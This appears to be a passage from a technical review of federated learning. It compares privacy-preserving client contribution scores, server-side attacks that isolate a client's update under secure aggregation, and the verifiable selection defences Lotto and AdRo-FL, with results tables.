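Each client knows its own update, so it can run tests that the server cannot. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define two contribution scores for organisations that all take part in every round. Everyone has the old global model M_0 and the new one M. If U_i is client i's part of the change, only client i can also test M_0 + U_i, which contains its update alone, and M − U_i, which contains everyone else's. The server gives all clients the same test data, and v measures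 how well a model performs on it.

To compute the Fair-Private score, the server averages two differences for each client: the leave-one-out score, v(M) − v(M − U_i), and the gain from adding the client's update to the old model, v(M_0 + U_i) − v(M_0). It then scales these averages so that they add up to v(M). Each client reports its own differences, so it can exaggerate them.

The Everybody-Else score tries to prevent this by using only the other clients' reports. Client j reports how much the others contribute as r_j, the average of v(M) − v(M_0 + U_j) and v(M − U_j) − v(M_0). Client i's score is proportional to the sum of r_j over all clients except i, and the server again scales the scores to add up to v(M).

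Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give an example in which A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 and C contributes 2. The last column adds a false report by A.

| Client | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Everybody-Else if A reports zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |

Everybody-Else ranks the honest reports correctly but gives A a quarter of the total. The scores get even closer with more clients. If nine clients' contributions add up, a client's share of the total ranges from 10.9% if it contributes nothing to 12.5% if it contributes everything. The ranking may be useful, but payments in proportion to these scores would be almost equal.

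In the last column, A, the least useful client, ranks first by reporting zero, which is a more serious problem. The proof that clients cannot directly manipulate their own scores relies on each client's report being left out of its own sum. But A's report does enter the other clients' sums, so reporting zero lowers their scores, and the scaling then raises A's. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that false reports can lower other clients' scores and suggest using a median or looking for anomalies, but they tested neither. In a test with six clients, a single client's report accounted for 13% to 31% of another client's score.

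Both scores work well when reports are honest. The next table shows how closely their rankings of nine clients matched an approximate Shapley ranking, which requires each client's separate update. A value of 1 means identical rankings.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tissue images | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
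| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With 15 clients on CIFAR-10, leave-one-out fell to 0.43, while the two new scores stayed at about 0.87.

In the misbehaviour test, one of nine clients trained on false labels, and Jaramillo Velez and colleagues counted how often it received the lowest score in ten runs. It came last more often with both new scores than with leave-one-out or cosine similarity, and almost as often as with the approximate Shapley value. The rates appear only in a bar chart. The test was easy because all clients had IID data and the attacker reported its scores honestly. The attacker could have lied about its scores, and if the data had not been IID, an honest client with rare data might also have come last.

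These scores keep updates hidden but show the server how well each client's own model performs. If the test data contained only the target class and v were the negative loss, the second difference in the Fair-Private score would equal the loss-difference score for a single client, up to scale. UpSampling could then use a score for each client without access to individual updates. But the scores would show the server which clients hold the target class, which might reveal a language or a diagnosis. Every client would also receive the target sample, which is one of the things a dropping attacker needs.

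### When the server is the attacker

Secure aggregation protects a client only if enough of the others in the round are honest. In the example, if A and C tell the server their updates, it can subtract 4 and 1 from 12 to recover B's update. A server can exploit this by selecting the victim together with clients it controls, which may be fake. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) calls this a biased selection attack.

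The server can approximate client B's update without colluders by selecting A, B and C in one round and only A and C in the next, then subtracting the second sum from the first. This works if both rounds start from the same or nearly the same model. Nguyen and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and six per round. They used the approximation to tell whether a given image had been in the victim's training data, and were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

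The server may need fewer colluders than these examples suggest. Jiang and colleagues show that the protocol fails once 2t − s of the s participants collude. With s = 10 and t = 7, four colluders are enough. The server tells some honest clients that the victim has dropped out and others that it has not, and so collects the shares for both of the victim's masks.

UpSampling lets the server choose clients in the way this attack requires. A client that is often sampled with the same partners cannot tell whether the server is doing this to protect a group or to isolate a victim.

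### Lotto's verifiable draw

In Lotto, each client determines for itself whether it can take part. It feeds the round number and its secret key into a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that the client calculated it correctly. The client may join if the number is below a public threshold. Participants check one another's proofs and sign the list of participants, and they stop if the lists differ.

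The threshold admits about 30% more clients than needed, and the server removes the surplus. A malicious server could remove only honest clients, which would raise the average share of colluders by a factor of up to 1.3. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, 1,000 of 200,000 clients collude and each round has 200 places. Without protection, the server could fill every place with colluders, but with Lotto the chance that colluders fill more than 5% of the places is about one in eight million.

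For score-based selection, the server excludes the clients with the lowest scores, then holds the same draw among the rest. It may exclude honest clients on purpose, so the fraction it can exclude has to be limited. If 5% of all clients collude and the server excludes 75% of them all, choosing only honest ones, colluders make up 20% of the remaining clients.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with 700 clients and 70 places, excluding any client in the bottom fifth for either speed or data quality. Lotto reached the target accuracy about as fast as Oort on one task and 1.1 times as fast on two others. It was 1.6 to 3 times as fast as random selection. The protection made rounds up to 10% longer and added less than 1% to network traffic, but participants' time per round rose by up to 40%. It also requires an outside authority to issue keys and register identities.

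Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Lotto approximates score-based selection poorly when only a minority of clients are useful, the situation UpSampling is designed for.

### AdRo-FL's minimums and published scores

Hossain, Aljoby and colleagues (2025), in *AdRo-FL*, propose one method for clients that belong to trusted groups, such as the branches of a company, and another for clients that do not trust one another. In the first, the head of each group withholds all its members unless the server has selected at least C of them. If each member colludes with probability φ, the chance that C members include fewer than two honest ones is

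φ^C + Cφ^(C−1)(1 − φ).

For φ = 0.3, C = 7 keeps this below 1%. (One passage in the paper gives 12, but the formula and the paper's own table give 7.)

This minimum does not stop every two-round attack. With C = 2, the server could select three members of a group in one round and two of them in the next. Both selections meet the minimum, but subtracting the second sum from the first isolates the third member's update. Hossain and colleagues demonstrate safety only for the case where the server first selects exactly two clients from a group.

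In the second method, each client signs a score based on its loss, gradient size and amount of data. The server publishes all the scores and signatures, and the top-scoring 80% of clients enter a verifiable random draw. The signatures stop the server from changing a score, but a client can still lie about its own. Publishing the scores also reduces privacy. Clients with a poorly learned class tend to have high losses, so the list could help an attacker decide whom to block.

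Hossain and colleagues criticise Lotto for using the round number in its draw, because a server could prepare fake clients with keys that will win the draw. Lotto already limits this risk by having the outside authority generate the keys. AdRo-FL uses the published scores in place of the round number.

In tests with 100 clients and 20 places, the second method reached given accuracies on CIFAR-10 an average of 1.58 times as fast as random selection, and its final accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 57.9%. On photographs of house numbers, it was only 1.02 times as fast, and its final accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Its published results for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST match those for one version of the group method to the exact round. Two different selection rules are unlikely to produce such a match, so the results may contain a copying error. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Jiang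 and colleagues measured accuracy on a class under attack.

### How much scoring survives

On the 2022 datasets, UpSampling kept most of its benefit against dropping under secure aggregation alone. Limits on a dishonest server restrict how much any score can affect selection. Excluding a fraction d of clients multiplies every other client's chance of selection by 1/(1 − d), so excluding a fifth is like up-sampling the rest with λ = 1.25.

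The next table applies this to the DBPedia example, with 60 clients, ten places and ten surviving target clients, all of whom stay in the pool. It assumes that three of the 60 clients collude with the server, and it omits Lotto's extra factor of 1.3.

| Selection rule | Target updates per round | Colluders' average share, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from everyone | 1.67 | 5% |
| Lowest fifth excluded | 2.08 | 6% |
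| Lowest third excluded | 2.5 | 7.5% |
| Lowest half excluded | 3.33 | 10% |
| UpSampling, λ = 2, unchecked | 3.33 | 30% |

Excluding a third of the clients would restore the normal number of target updates. The server would only need to rank the survivors among the top 40 clients, which is easier with shared credit than ranking them among the top 15. But the excluded clients would never take part, whereas under UpSampling each unlisted client still takes part in about one round in nine.

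To imitate UpSampling more closely, the server could publish the list of favoured clients and give them a higher threshold in the verifiable draw. With λ = 2, colluders could then at most double their usual share, and unlisted clients would still take part. But an attacker on the network could use the published list to choose which clients to block. No study appears to have measured target accuracy with both hidden updates and verifiable selection.
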